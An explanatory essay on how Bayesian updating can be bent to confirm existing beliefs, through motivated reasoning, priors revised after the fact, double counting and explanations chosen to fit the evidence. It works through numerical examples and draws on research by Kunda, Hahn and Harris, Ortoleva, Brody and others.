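# When Bayesian updating only confirms what you already believed, and how to detect it

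## Bayes' rule, motivated reasoning and rationalisation

Bayesian updating is a method of revising beliefs when new evidence comes in. A person holds a claim with some credence, a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true), and uses Bayes' rule to raise or lower that number. Many philosophers and psychologists treat the rule as the standard for learning from evidence. But the person supplies the numbers that go into it, so someone who wants to keep a belief, or simply takes it for granted, can supply numbers that preserve it even when the calculation is correct.

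*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological research, quotes Francis Bacon's 1620 remark that the human understanding, once it has adopted an opinion, draws everything else in to support it. Bayes' rule lets us identify more precisely where this happens, and a small example is enough to show how the rule works.

### The rule in odds form

Ana suspects, with credence 0.6, that a friend is avoiding her. This is her prior, her credence before taking a given piece of evidence into account. She sends the friend a message and waits a day. She thinks that a friend who was avoiding her would leave the message unanswered with probability 0.8, and that one who was merely busy or forgetful would do so with probability 0.4.

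The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. Ana's prior odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The evidence enters through the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. For silence that is 0.8/0.4 = 2. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

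Silence raises Ana's odds that her friend is avoiding her from 1.5 to 3 (3 to 1), so her posterior (her credence after the evidence) is 75%. A reply has probability 0.2 if the friend is avoiding her and 0.6 if not, a likelihood ratio of one third, so it lowers her odds from 1.5 to 0.5, a probability of 33%.

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. If H is the claim and E is the evidence, the probability of H given E is P(H)P(E|H)/P(E), and the probability of not-H given E is P(not-H)P(E|not-H)/P(E). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E) and leaves the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. It also follows, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, that E supports H only if E is more likely when H is true than when H is false. People often neglect how likely E is when H is false. Nickerson cites several experiments in which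 participants attended to how well the evidence fitted their favoured hypothesis and ignored how well it fitted the alternative. If Ana's busy friends also ignored 80% of her messages, silence would not support her suspicion, however well it matched it.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Before the day is over Ana does not know whether a reply will come, but she can work out how likely each outcome is by her own lights. Silence has probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, and a reply has the remaining 0.36. The average of her two possible posteriors, weighted by those probabilities, is

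0.64 × 0.75 + 0.36 × 0.333 = 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60

which is exactly where she started. This is no accident of the numbers. H is true either together with E or together with not-E, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E) = P(E)P(H|E) + P(not-E)P(H|not-E)

The left-hand side is the prior and the right-hand side is the expected posterior. The same derivation works for any number of outcomes, as long as exactly one of them must occur. Mathematicians call this equality the martingale property. The name "conservation of expected evidence" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post of the same name.

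Ana can expect confirmation without violating the theorem. She thinks it 64% likely that her credence will rise by 15 points, but a less probable fall of nearly 27 points offsets that expected gain. The more confident she is at the start, the larger the possible loss is relative to the possible gain. If she had begun at 95%, silence would have raised her credence only to 97.4%, while a reply would have lowered it to 86.4%. Someone who is nearly sure, and who expects her predictions to keep coming true, should therefore gain very little confidence each time they do and lose a good deal when they don't.

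Now suppose that the reply arrives and Ana reads it as the politeness of someone keeping their distance. She treats it as mild evidence of avoidance, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and her credence rises to 69%. Silence would have raised it to 75%, so both outcomes raise her credence. The weighted average of her posteriors is now 0.73, when it should equal her prior of 0.60, so at least one of these numbers must change. If she thought on Monday that by Tuesday she would have good reason to be at 69% or higher, she already had that reason on Monday.

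The inconsistency also appears in the likelihoods. Ana gave a probability of 0.8 that a friend who was avoiding her would stay silent, so the probability of a reply from that friend was 0.2, compared with 0.6 from a friend who was not avoiding her. A reply could be evidence of avoidance only if it were more likely from a friend who was avoiding her. She could believe that. Perhaps people who avoid her are scrupulous about answering and reply 75% of the time, while her real friends are careless and reply only half the time. A reply would then justifiably raise her probability of avoidance to 69%, but she would also have to accept silence as evidence against avoidance, which would lower it to 43%.

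The same result can be shown with bets. Suppose Ana will buy or sell, at a price matching her credence, a ticket that pays $100 if the friend is avoiding her. A bookmaker who knows her habits buys the ticket from her on Monday for $60 and sells it back on Tuesday for $75 if the friend has not replied, or $69 if the friend has. The bookmaker makes at least $9 whether or not the friend is avoiding her.

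Yudkowsky's own, grimmer example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described in 1631 how the courts reasoned about them. The courts took an evil life as proof of guilt, but also a good one, because witches were thought to dissemble. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. Spee could see that opposite evidence led to the same conclusion because he sat with many of the accused. Someone following a single trial would have heard only one of these inferences, which might have sounded reasonable on its own. Yudkowsky sees this as the reason scientists write down their predictions in advance.

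There is an honest version of Ana's move that looks much like the dishonest one. Replies differ, and a curt reply may well be a bad sign even though replies in general are a good one. Say that a friend who is avoiding her sends a curt reply with probability 0.15 and a warm one with probability 0.05, and that a friend who is not sends a curt reply with probability 0.10 and a warm one with probability 0.50. A curt reply then takes Ana to 69%, the same figure as before, and a warm one takes her to 13%. The average over silence, curtness and warmth is again 0.60. What separates this Ana from the other is a fact about a message she did not receive: a warm reply would have changed her mind. (Whether it is always irrational to expect one's credence to drift in a known direction is a further and disputed question, since the theorem assumes a reasoner who will recognise what the evidence is and respond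 to it by the rule.)

### Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias and rationalisation

Ana may read a polite message as a snub because she wants that conclusion. She may have already complained about the friend to many people they both know, and would look foolish if the friend had just been busy. The psychologist Ziva Kunda's standard account of such cases distinguishes an accuracy goal, which is wanting to reach the right answer, whatever it is, from a directional goal, which is wanting to reach a particular answer. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argued that both goals work by influencing which beliefs and strategies a person brings to a problem. Someone with an accuracy goal uses those that seem most appropriate, while someone with a directional goal uses those most likely to produce the conclusion they want.

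Kunda reviewed experiments on the motive to be accurate, in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others were less swayed by first impressions, for instance when judging guilt in a simulated murder trial. When participants learned that they would have to justify their judgments after they had already seen the evidence, it made no difference, presumably because they had already taken the evidence in. Wanting to be accurate does not prevent every error. In another study, participants who expected to justify themselves let irrelevant information dilute their predictions more than other participants did.

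The limits on directional goals are the part of Kunda's account that matters most for Bayesian reasoning. People try to assemble a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion only if they succeed. In one experiment, researchers led some participants to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion that way, then asked for memories bearing on the trait. Those who had learned to value introversion tended to recall introverted episodes first, and recalled more of them. Yet in related work, extraverts still rated themselves as clearly more outgoing than introverts did, whichever trait the researchers had praised. The motive biased the search through memory, but what people remembered still limited what they could conclude. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for the result, because people see their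 justification but don't see that a different wish would have produced a different one. A correct Bayesian calculation can make this illusion especially convincing.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which a directional motive affects how a person seeks, reads, weighs or remembers evidence. The term is sometimes used more narrowly. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reserves it for cases where directional goals are strong and dominate accuracy goals, while allowing that one person can have strong goals of both kinds.

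Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence, or readings of evidence, that fit a belief one already has, whether or not one wants the belief to be true. Nickerson distinguishes a motivated form from an unmotivated one, which appears even in tasks where people have no stake in the answer. In a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, participants had to discover the rule behind a triplet of numbers such as 2-4-6. Many guessed something like "successive even numbers" and then tested only triplets that fitted the guess, which could never reveal that the true rule was broader. If Ana dreaded losing her friend and still saw rejection in every message, she would be showing confirmation bias against her own wishes.

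In rationalisation, the conclusion comes before the reasons. As Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) define it in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, a person favours a conclusion because of something that has little bearing on its truth, such as self-interest, and then looks for a justification, and the same factor biases the search. The person is not lying, because the definition requires them to accept, at least for the moment, that the justification supports the belief. Rationalisation is narrower than motivated reasoning, because a wish can steer attention or memory well before anybody has settled on a conclusion and begun to argue for it.

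In Bayesian terms, rationalisation is using Bayes' rule backwards. Used forwards, the rule takes a prior and a likelihood ratio and gives a posterior. But any two of these quantities fix the third, so Ana can also start from the posterior she wants. If she wants to be at 70% after the reply, or odds of about 2.33, she divides by her prior odds of 1.5 to get the likelihood ratio she needs, about 1.56. If she would settle for staying at 60%, she needs a ratio of exactly 1, which means the reply must be uninformative. She then looks for a plausible reason to think replies are that informative. Few people work this out explicitly. The finished calculation looks the same in either direction, so inspecting it will not reveal the order in which she chose the numbers.

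### What the rule takes from the reasoner

Ana supplied more than the two likelihoods and the prior. Anyone who applies the rule to a question of ordinary life has to provide all of the following:

- a prior. Ana's was 0.6. Had it been 0.9, the very same reply would have left her at 75%, the figure that silence produced from 0.6.
- a model, meaning an account of how the evidence comes about, which settles the likelihoods. Ana's model was her view of how busy friends and evasive friends treat messages. She fixed it beforehand, though people can also pick an explanation once they know what they have to explain.
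- a degree of trust in the source. If a mutual acquaintance reports that the friend is swamped at work, Ana has to decide what the acquaintance's word is worth.
- a reading of the evidence, and a weight for it. "Maybe next week" might be a plan or a brush-off, and might count for a lot or for next to nothing.
- a choice of what to look at. Ana can ring the friend, reread last year's messages, or stop enquiring once she has heard enough.

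According to Hutmacher and colleagues, motives can affect memory, exposure to new information and the evaluation of information already in hand. Each of these relates to one or more items on the list.

The rule guarantees that the output is consistent with these inputs, but not that the inputs are sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents two core norms: a person's credences at any one time should obey the laws of probability, and new evidence should change them by eliminating the possibilities it excludes and rescaling the rest. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation breaks the first norm, and would pay $105 for a pair of bets that together return $100. The norms rule out this kind of inconsistency, but they don't determine whether seeing a hundred black ravens should make a person more confident that the next one will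 be black, because some coherent priors have that consequence and others have the opposite one. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians want further constraints, such as spreading credence evenly where there is no reason to do otherwise, but they have not agreed on which ones.

If Ana starts at 99.9% and a friendly reply lowers her to 99.7%, her arithmetic is correct. After five replies to five separate messages, each with a likelihood ratio of one third, she would still be at 80%. That is the right answer if she had good grounds for starting at 99.9%, but the arithmetic is just as correct if she had none. Hutmacher and colleagues argue more generally that weighing new evidence against old evidence is only as rational as the way a person acquired the old evidence.

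*What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014), a critical survey of research on bias, points to results that connect coherence with truth, including a proof that updating by Bayes' rule maximises the expected accuracy of one's beliefs after sampling evidence. But the expectation in such proofs is calculated from a probability distribution, and in practice the reasoner has only her own. If that distribution is badly wrong, her beliefs can be badly wrong too, even when she follows the policy that is best according to it.

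Laboratory work suggests that people's judgments can be coherent without being accurate. In the 1960s psychologists showed people coloured chips drawn from one of two bags, say one with 60% red chips and one with 40%, and asked how confident they were about which bag it was. People revised their confidence in the right direction, but by less than Bayes' rule required. Hahn and Harris report that the answers fitted the rule better when researchers used the participants' own estimates of how the chips were distributed instead of the true figures.

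### When an odd-looking update is a bias

If reasoners supply their own inputs, an observer who thinks Ana has updated too little may only have discovered that Ana has different inputs. Hahn and Harris raise this objection to much of the research on motivated reasoning. Their best example is a set of experiments on optimism in which participants estimated their own risk of some misfortune, learned how common it is in the population, and estimated their risk again. Participants appeared to revise their estimates more when the news was good than when it was bad.

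Such a study can misclassify even a perfectly rational person as optimistic. Suppose a woman believes that half of all people get a certain disease. She has no family history of it, which she takes to cut her odds to a third of the average, so she puts her risk at 25%. The experimenter then tells her that the true rate is 40%, and the same calculation now gives her 18%. But the experimenter compares 40% with her 25%, classifies the figure as bad news, and records that she became more optimistic in response. Hahn and Harris cite simulations in which this kind of misclassification was enough to make a whole population of rational agents look optimistic. Hutmacher and colleagues note a rebuttal published in 2017. Still, the measure cannot establish that people are optimistic, because it gives the same result for simulated agents designed to have no optimism.

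Hahn and Harris would call a deviation a bias only if it is systematic, meaning that it shows up on average across a broad range of cases, and if some available procedure would be more accurate. Optimism about one's own future does poorly on the first criterion, since people who are too hopeful about rare misfortunes tend to be too pessimistic about common ones. They find it "far from clear" how much bias of this kind human thinking contains. Hutmacher and colleagues, reviewing the field eleven years later, are less sceptical and call motivated reasoning a stable and robust phenomenon. Yet they concede that in many studies nobody has specified what an unbiased answer would look like, which was a good part of Hahn and Harris's complaint.

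Their standard suits claims about people in general, where researchers can average over many judgments and sometimes know the truth. It is of little use to Ana, who is judging one friend and has no correct answer to check against. The conflict between her two readings is a different sort of evidence. If her probability that the friend is avoiding her would rise after silence and also after any reply, her reasoning is at fault, whether or not the friend is avoiding her and whatever prior would have been sensible. Her own probabilities are enough to show this, provided that someone can establish what she would have concluded from the reply that never came.

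## Choosing the prior, and changing it after the evidence is in

Marta has put her savings into her brother's new restaurant, and before it opens she wants to know how likely it is to be profitable by the end of its third year. She can't get the answer from Bayes' rule alone, because the rule needs a prior.

An obvious source for the prior is a base rate, the share of similar ventures that have succeeded. But the restaurant belongs to many groups of similar ventures, called reference classes, and their rates differ. Suppose that 40% of new restaurants in the city eventually become profitable, that 55% of those with an experienced chef do, and that seven of the ten on her brother's street did. The smaller groups resemble his restaurant more closely but contain fewer cases, and there is no agreed formula for weighing resemblance against sample size. Marta has also watched her brother run a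 café well for years, and she has a good feeling about the restaurant. She settles on 80%. All of these sources are respectable, even the hunch, which may sum up experience she can't put into words. But wishful thinking can influence how she uses each of them, because she can stop looking once she finds a reference class she likes.

Subjective Bayesians would allow Marta's 80%, or 30%, so long as the number fits her other credences. Objective Bayesians are stricter, but their best-known rule, the principle of indifference, says to spread credence evenly over the possibilities, and the results depend on how one describes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a square with sides between 1 and 4 centimetres long. Spreading credence evenly over the possible lengths gives a probability of 1/3 that the sides are shorter than 2 centimetres. Spreading it evenly over the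 possible areas, from 1 to 16 square centimetres, gives 3/15, or 1/5. A more elaborate version of the rule, based on symmetries such as a change of units, gives 1/2. Defenders reply that nobody can be equally ignorant about the lengths and the areas, so at least one of those judgments must be mistaken. Even if they are right, somebody has to decide which, just as Marta has to decide which restaurants are like her brother's.

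### Working backwards to a prior

After a year the accounts show a heavy loss. Marta had thought beforehand that a restaurant on its way to profit had a 0.08 probability of losing this much in its first year, and that one that would never make a profit had a 0.8 probability. The likelihood ratio is one tenth, so her prior odds of 4 fall to 0.4, and her credence should fall from 80% to 29%.

She would rather stay at 80%. She can't dispute the accounts, and she remembers her likelihoods, but she can revise her story of where she started. Just as Ana could work back from a wanted posterior to a likelihood ratio, Marta can work back to a prior:

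prior odds needed = wanted posterior odds ÷ likelihood ratio

Dividing odds of 4 by 0.1 gives odds of 40, or a probability of 97.6%. So she tells her husband that she had been practically certain of success and that the accounts have brought her down to 80%. The arithmetic is correct, and she even seems open-minded because she reports losing almost 18 percentage points of confidence.

| Strength of the contrary evidence | Where someone at 80% should end up | Where she must claim to have started to end at 80% |
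|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 88.9% |
| 10 to 1 | 29% | 97.6% |
| 100 to 1 | 4% | 99.75% |

The last two priors differ by only about two percentage points, although the evidence in the bottom row is ten times as strong. Few people can tell whether they were 97.6% or 99.75% sure of something, and most would describe both as "very sure". Near 100%, a small change to the prior that nobody can check is enough to offset a great deal of contrary evidence.

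If Marta would do this after any bad accounts, she violates conservation of expected evidence. Before the accounts arrived, she thought there was a 22.4% chance of a heavy loss and a 77.6% chance of no heavy loss, which would have raised her confidence to about 95%. If she replaces her 29% posterior after a heavy loss with 80%, the weighted average of her posteriors rises from 80% to 91.5%, so she could have expected a gain of more than 11 points before seeing any figures.

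Some changes to a stated prior are honest corrections. Marta may have said 80% carelessly, while investing on terms that only someone far more confident would accept. Or, after the loss, she may recheck her figures for the street and find that they left out restaurants that closed within months. That omission was a mistake whatever the accounts showed, and correcting it lowers her prior. If the correction had raised her prior, we would want to know whether she would also have looked for mistakes after a good year.

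### Certainty, double counting and hindsight

If Marta had started at exactly 100%, she would have had no reason to refit her prior, because the evidence couldn't have lowered it. Her odds would have been infinite, and a tenth of infinity is still infinity. A prior of 0 can't change either, since zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. Some Bayesians therefore hold that a person should give every logically consistent claim a credence above 0, a norm they call regularity. In a well-known counterexample, someone who spreads credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin must give zero probability to a bias of exactly 0.5. But "my brother would never mislead me about money" isn't a point on a continuum, and no later evidence can change the mind of a person who treats it as certain.

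Brody (2022), in *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians*, simulated reasoners who rule out the truth from the start. With two options, their credence never moves. In the three-option case, the options were 1, 2 and 3, the truth was 2, and the reasoners began with 50% on 1 and 50% on 3. They quickly became confident in one false option, stayed there for a while, then switched to the other, and kept switching between the two. Reasoners who gave the truth even a 10% chance all reached it eventually. The switching depends on the truth lying midway between the two false options, so that the evidence never permanently favours either. If the truth were closer to one of them, the reasoners would settle on that option and become increasingly sure of it.

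Double counting is easier to commit by accident. Suppose Marta would have been at 50% without her brother's record at the café, but that record raised her to 80% because she thought it four times as likely if he could run a restaurant profitably than if he couldn't. The bad accounts then lower her odds to 0.4, or 29%. She consoles herself by remembering how well he did with the café and multiplies her odds by four again, which raises them to 1.6, or 62%, even though her prior already included the café. Forgetting makes this mistake more likely, because people can stay confident after forgetting why, and when they remember the reason, it feels like a new one.

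Bayes' rule prevents this if it is applied strictly. Marta is now certain that the café did well, so the café's success has probability 1 whether or not the restaurant will do well. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and updating on the café's success again would leave her estimate for the restaurant unchanged.

Hindsight distorts people's memory of their priors. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how probable various outcomes were, and later asked them to recall their answers. When people believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. Marta may similarly come to feel that she always expected a bad first year. She would then think her 80% already allowed for the loss and see no reason to lower it. To check whether it did, she would need a number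 written down beforehand.

### Old evidence and new theories

The safeguard against double counting creates its own difficulty. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entails an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not account for. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for at least fifty years. The result rightly made Einstein more confident in his theory. But if he was already certain of the data, updating on them should not have changed his confidence. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this problem of old evidence in 1980 as an objection to the Bayesian account of what it means for evidence to support a theory. John Earman later argued that it also threatens the updating rule, because Einstein changed his credence without any new observation.

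If Einstein could gain confidence from facts that every astronomer knew, why can't Marta gain some from the café? The standard reply, which several philosophers gave in 1983, is that Einstein learned that his theory entailed the old data. He had been unsure of this logical fact, so he could update on it. But this reply assumes that people can be uncertain about logic, while the probability axioms seem to require certainty about every logical truth. Earman also imagined a physics student who hears that relativity accounts for Mercury's orbit before she hears anything else about the theory. She was never unsure of that logical fact, yet she is right to lose some confidence in Newton.

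Another reply handles the student's case by changing how credences are revised when someone thinks of a new theory. She gives the new theory a share of her credence and keeps the ratios between her credences in the old ones. If two old theories stood at 1 to 2 and the new one comes in with a weight of 3, the old theories fall from 1/3 and 2/3 to 1/6 and 1/3, which is still a ratio of 1 to 2.

Neither reply helps Marta. Einstein's calculation could have failed, which would have given him reason to doubt his theory. Marta only thought of the café again, without learning anything new about it. If she looked up its old accounts and discovered that it too had lost heavily in its first year before recovering, she would learn something about how her brother's businesses develop. She could then justifiably become more hopeful, as long as she would have become less hopeful had the café made money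 from the start.

### Changing the prior after a surprise

A person who sees a very unexpected event may begin to doubt the prior that made it unexpected. Ortoleva (2012) formalizes this reaction in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*. In the model, a person has a prior over priors, which assigns a probability to each candidate prior, and she works with the most probable candidate. If her working prior gave an event a probability above a threshold, she updates that prior by Bayes' rule. Otherwise, she first uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the candidates, then adopts the one that is now most probable and updates it on the event.

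Ortoleva (2010), in a working paper of the same title, considers an investor who lives through a financial crisis. Suppose she initially gives a 90% probability to a calm model of the market, in which a crisis has a 1% chance, and 10% to a turbulent model, in which it has a 20% chance. When the crisis comes, she rejects the calm model because the 1% chance it gave a crisis is below her threshold of 5%. Multiplying each model's prior probability by the chance it gave a crisis yields 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for the calm model and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for the turbulent one. The turbulent model now has a probability of 69%, and she adopts it outright. A standard Bayesian would have kept both models, with the calm one at 31% and the turbulent one at 69%.

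Ortoleva means this as a description of how people overreact to unexpected news. Ortoleva's later survey, *Alternatives to Bayesian Updating* (2024), discusses people who question their initial prior separately from people with biases or motivated beliefs. Weinstein's *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (2010) comes closer to defending the practice. Someone whose prior allows only for a fair coin must still expect heads with probability 0.5 after a hundred heads in a row. Someone who allows for an unknown bias can learn from such a run, but if heads and tails alternate perfectly, she will become convinced that the coin is fair and the flips independent. An ideal Bayesian would have included every such pattern in the prior, which nobody can do. Weinstein proves that if someone occasionally breaks Bayes' rule, the sure loss a bookmaker can inflict on her is at most the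 probability, judged in advance, that she will change models, multiplied by the largest amount she stakes. If that probability is 1% and she never stakes more than $1,000, she can lose no more than $10. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that some non-Bayesian rules can even do better than Bayes' rule when the reasoner's model is wrong.

Weinstein's bound is useful only if changes of model are rare. Every particular sequence of a hundred coin flips is very improbable, so a person who treats each one as a surprise will change models every time. Marta had given a heavy loss a probability of 22.4%, so it was not very surprising, and at the same stakes her bound would be $224. Weinstein also points out that Ortoleva's model rules out very little, because one can choose the prior over priors to fit almost any pattern of revision.

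That freedom requires candidates that differ in their likelihoods. If they differ only in how probable they make the restaurant's success, Ortoleva's rule could never take Marta from 80% to 97.6%. A heavy loss had a probability of 22.4% under the 80% prior and 9.8% under the 97.6% prior, so the loss favours the prior she wants to abandon. The same is true whenever someone raises a prior to withstand contrary evidence, because the higher prior always makes that evidence less probable. The investor, by contrast, moved to a model that had predicted the crisis better.

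In *It Can Be Rational to Change Priors*, Ye argues that changing a prior without new evidence can be rational because the change may bring information the person would not otherwise get. This is a reply to the usual objection that a coherent person expects her own credences to be more accurate than any others, and so expects switching to make her less accurate. In a deliberately artificial example, a person gives probability 1/2 to each of two possibilities, and God promises to reveal the truth if she first moves to 1/3 and 2/3. Ye scores accuracy as the negative squared distance between credences and truth, so 0 is perfect. Over two periods, one before the promised revelation and one after, the person's expected total score is −1 if she keeps her credences and −5/9 if she switches.

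In more realistic cases, someone who changes sides may notice what was wrong with her old view, because people find flaws more easily in reasoning that goes against their beliefs. A scientist who becomes confident of a theory may also work harder at testing it. Ye accepts that the argument fails where evidence is already plentiful or will arrive whatever one believes, as Marta's accounts did. Ye also uses "prior" differently, to mean the standards by which a person judges evidence, which that person can change from now on. Marta's prior is her credence before she opened the accounts, a fact about the past that she can misreport but can't change.

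Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that you should sometimes keep a belief after losing the evidence for it. Suppose you spend a week building an exact duplicate of your own brain in a vat, and on Friday you switch it on. It has all your apparent memories, so on some widely held assumptions your evidence no longer shows which of the two you are. Schwarz thinks you should stay confident that you are the original, because you knew on Monday everything that was going to happen and rightly thought it irrelevant to the question. If you became unsure, you would foreseeably become less accurate. You might also pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if you ever went to school, and then sell it back for 60 cents once you were unsure. You could also manipulate your own beliefs. Someone with a worrying lump could arrange for a hundred duplicates of herself,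 all with harmless cysts, and then conclude that she was probably one of them.

Schwarz concedes that such cases are far-fetched and may have little practical relevance. But the principle behind them, that one should not revise a belief in response to information one rationally considered irrelevant to it, also shows when one may keep a belief. Marta could keep her 80% belief if she had merely forgotten her reasons for it, but not after accounts that she herself had judged to be 10 to 1 against it.

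### How long a strong prior lasts

Suppose Marta really did start at 97.6%, for good reasons or bad. Subjective Bayesians are criticized for letting her start anywhere, and they reply that shared evidence will eventually bring people together. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic theorem of this kind in 1962. Roughly, they proved that if two people agree about which courses of events have zero probability, each must be certain that their credences will merge as they keep observing the same things.

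Suppose one person gives a true claim a 99% probability and another gives it 1%, and they agree that each new piece of evidence is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. After ten pieces they are at 99.999% and 91%. The ratio between their odds is still 9,801 to 1, but their probabilities are now only about nine percentage points apart. Someone who began at one in a million would need 24 pieces to pass 90%. The example depends on their agreeing about the likelihoods, and people who disagree about those may not converge at all. The theorem also covers only what the two people must expect in the long run, and critics have replied that the long run may be too long.

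Brody calls someone whose strong prior outlasts a good deal of contrary evidence a "tenacious Bayesian". *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (Brody, Friston and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five options. The reasoner starts with 90% on the second option and 2.5% on each of the others, but the fourth is true. A noisy signal slowly reveals this, and the reasoner follows Bayes' rule throughout, but for a long time the credences hardly change. At the start, the natural logarithm of the odds of the fourth option against the second is −3.58. With the signal strength used in the paper, it rises by 0.32 per unit of time on average, so the two options take about 11 units to become equally probable.

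The time it takes to overcome a wrong prior therefore grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds. In Brody's earlier simulations with two options, reasoners who gave 99% to the false one had barely changed their view after two simulated years. By the same calculation, they would need about nine years on average to reach even odds, and someone who started at 80% would need just under three. The quality of the evidence matters more, because doubling the noise quadruples the time. Brody also gave two reasoners the same evidence but 96% confidence in different options. The gap between their views typically took about 100 years to halve when the signal was weak and 2 years when it was eleven times as strong. In about half of the runs with the weak signal, the gap widened for some 40 years.

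These simulations show that people can follow Bayes' rule and still change their beliefs slowly, or even move further apart after seeing the same evidence. They don't show that the priors were sensible, because Brody assigns them. Brody suggests that people who kept believing the 2020 US presidential election was rigged, after many courts had thrown out the lawsuits, were reasoning correctly from strongly skewed priors. Some may have been, but people who quietly raised their prior after each ruling would have ended up with the same belief. A motive that affects only the prior hardly shows in the credences that follow.

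More evidence can still distinguish the two. If Marta truly started at 97.6%, the first bad accounts take her to 80%, and a second set, equally damning and independent of the first, must take her to 29%. To be at 80% after both, she would have to say she had started at 99.75%, which contradicts the 97.6% she gave her husband a year earlier.

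## Choosing the explanation after seeing the evidence

Marta's accounts counted heavily against the restaurant because she had decided beforehand how likely a bad first year was in each case. Most people instead interpret the evidence only after seeing it. Their interpretation depends on their model of how the evidence came about, and someone who chooses that model afterwards can make almost any outcome support the same belief.

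Daniel thinks there is an even chance that his manager plans to promote him. He has sent her a draft report, and she will either return it with detailed criticism or approve it with thanks. She might be a coach, who gives detailed criticism to people she wants to promote, or a troubleshooter, who criticises mainly the people she has doubts about. He gives each possibility a probability of one half.

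| Model | Chance of criticism if she plans to promote him | Chance of criticism if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Coach | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Troubleshooter | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Suppose she criticises the draft. Daniel's prior credence in a promotion is 50%, so criticism had a probability of 0.6 under the coach model and 0.5 under the troubleshooter model. The coach model fits better, so he decides that she is a coach. That makes the likelihood ratio 0.8/0.4 = 2, and his credence in a promotion rises to 67%.

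Suppose instead that she passes the draft. A pass had a probability of 0.4 under the coach model and 0.5 under the troubleshooter model, so now he decides she is a troubleshooter who leaves good people alone. The likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.3, and his credence rises to 70%.

Daniel is doing best-fit updating, which means adopting the single model that makes the observed evidence most probable and dropping the others. Both outcomes make him more hopeful, which violates conservation of expected evidence. Ana also violated it when she took both silence and a reply as signs of avoidance, but she contradicted her own likelihoods. Daniel's likelihoods are consistent within each model, so we can see his error only by comparing the model he used with the one he would have used if the draft had come back differently.

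A Bayesian would keep both models and average over them. After criticism, the coach model gets a weight of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or 55%, and the troubleshooter model gets 45%. The coach model implies a 67% chance of promotion and the troubleshooter model 30%, for a weighted average of 50%. If the draft passes, the weights are 44% and 56%, the implied chances are 25% and 70%, and the average is again 50%. As long as Daniel doesn't know what kind of manager he has, her response shouldn't change his estimate of his chance of promotion. He went wrong by treating a 55% chance that she is a coach as a certainty.

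This can happen even if he doesn't want the promotion. His colleague Priya considers the same two models but gives him only a 30% chance. For her, the troubleshooter model fits criticism better, by 0.58 to 0.52, and the coach model fits a pass better, by 0.48 to 0.42. If she also adopts whichever model fits best, criticism lowers her credence to 16% and a pass lowers it to 12.5%. With these two models, anyone who starts above 37.5% becomes more confident of the promotion whatever the manager does, and anyone who starts below it becomes less confident. Aina (2024) proves in *Tailored Stories* that such a threshold exists whenever two models imply opposite conclusions for each of two possible outcomes. People on opposite sides of the threshold will move further apart whichever outcome they see.

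### Explanations supplied by other people

Daniel thought of both models himself, but people often get their explanations from someone with an interest in the conclusion. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies persuaders who can't change the facts and can only propose ways of interpreting them. It assumes that the audience adopts whichever proposed model best fits the facts, given the audience's prior.

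Their main example is an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for the entrepreneur's chance of success. If that chance has stayed constant, the record implies a 57% probability that the sixth company will succeed. The entrepreneur suggests that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the probability to 80%. This explanation also fits the record better. The record had a probability of 8.3% if the chance changed and 1.7% if it stayed constant. The investor therefore adopts the entrepreneur's explanation, even if the chance was in fact constant.

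But the entrepreneur looked at the record before deciding where to put the change. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that audiences don't take this into account. Suppose the investor had thought in advance that there was a 10% probability of a change, equally likely in any of the four gaps between companies. After seeing the record and averaging over all the possibilities, she would put the probability of a change at 20% and the sixth company's chance at 61%. The fit of the entrepreneur's model is some evidence for it, but much weaker evidence than the investor took it to be.

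There is a limit to what such models can achieve, because one that fits the evidence very well can't move beliefs far. Since the evidence can't have a probability above 1 even if the claim is true, Bayes' rule implies that

overall probability of the evidence ≤ prior ÷ posterior

A model that takes a claim from 1% to 50% must therefore give the evidence a probability of at most 2%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example that nobody could convince you that a basketball player is the next LeBron James because he made one free throw. Players make free throws all the time, and a model in which one is strong evidence of such rare talent would have to treat made free throws as extremely rare. The same trade-off means that when persuaders compete, the evidence tends to change the audience's mind very little. Each persuader needs a model that fits the evidence better than the other's, and the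 best-fitting models make the evidence look unsurprising.

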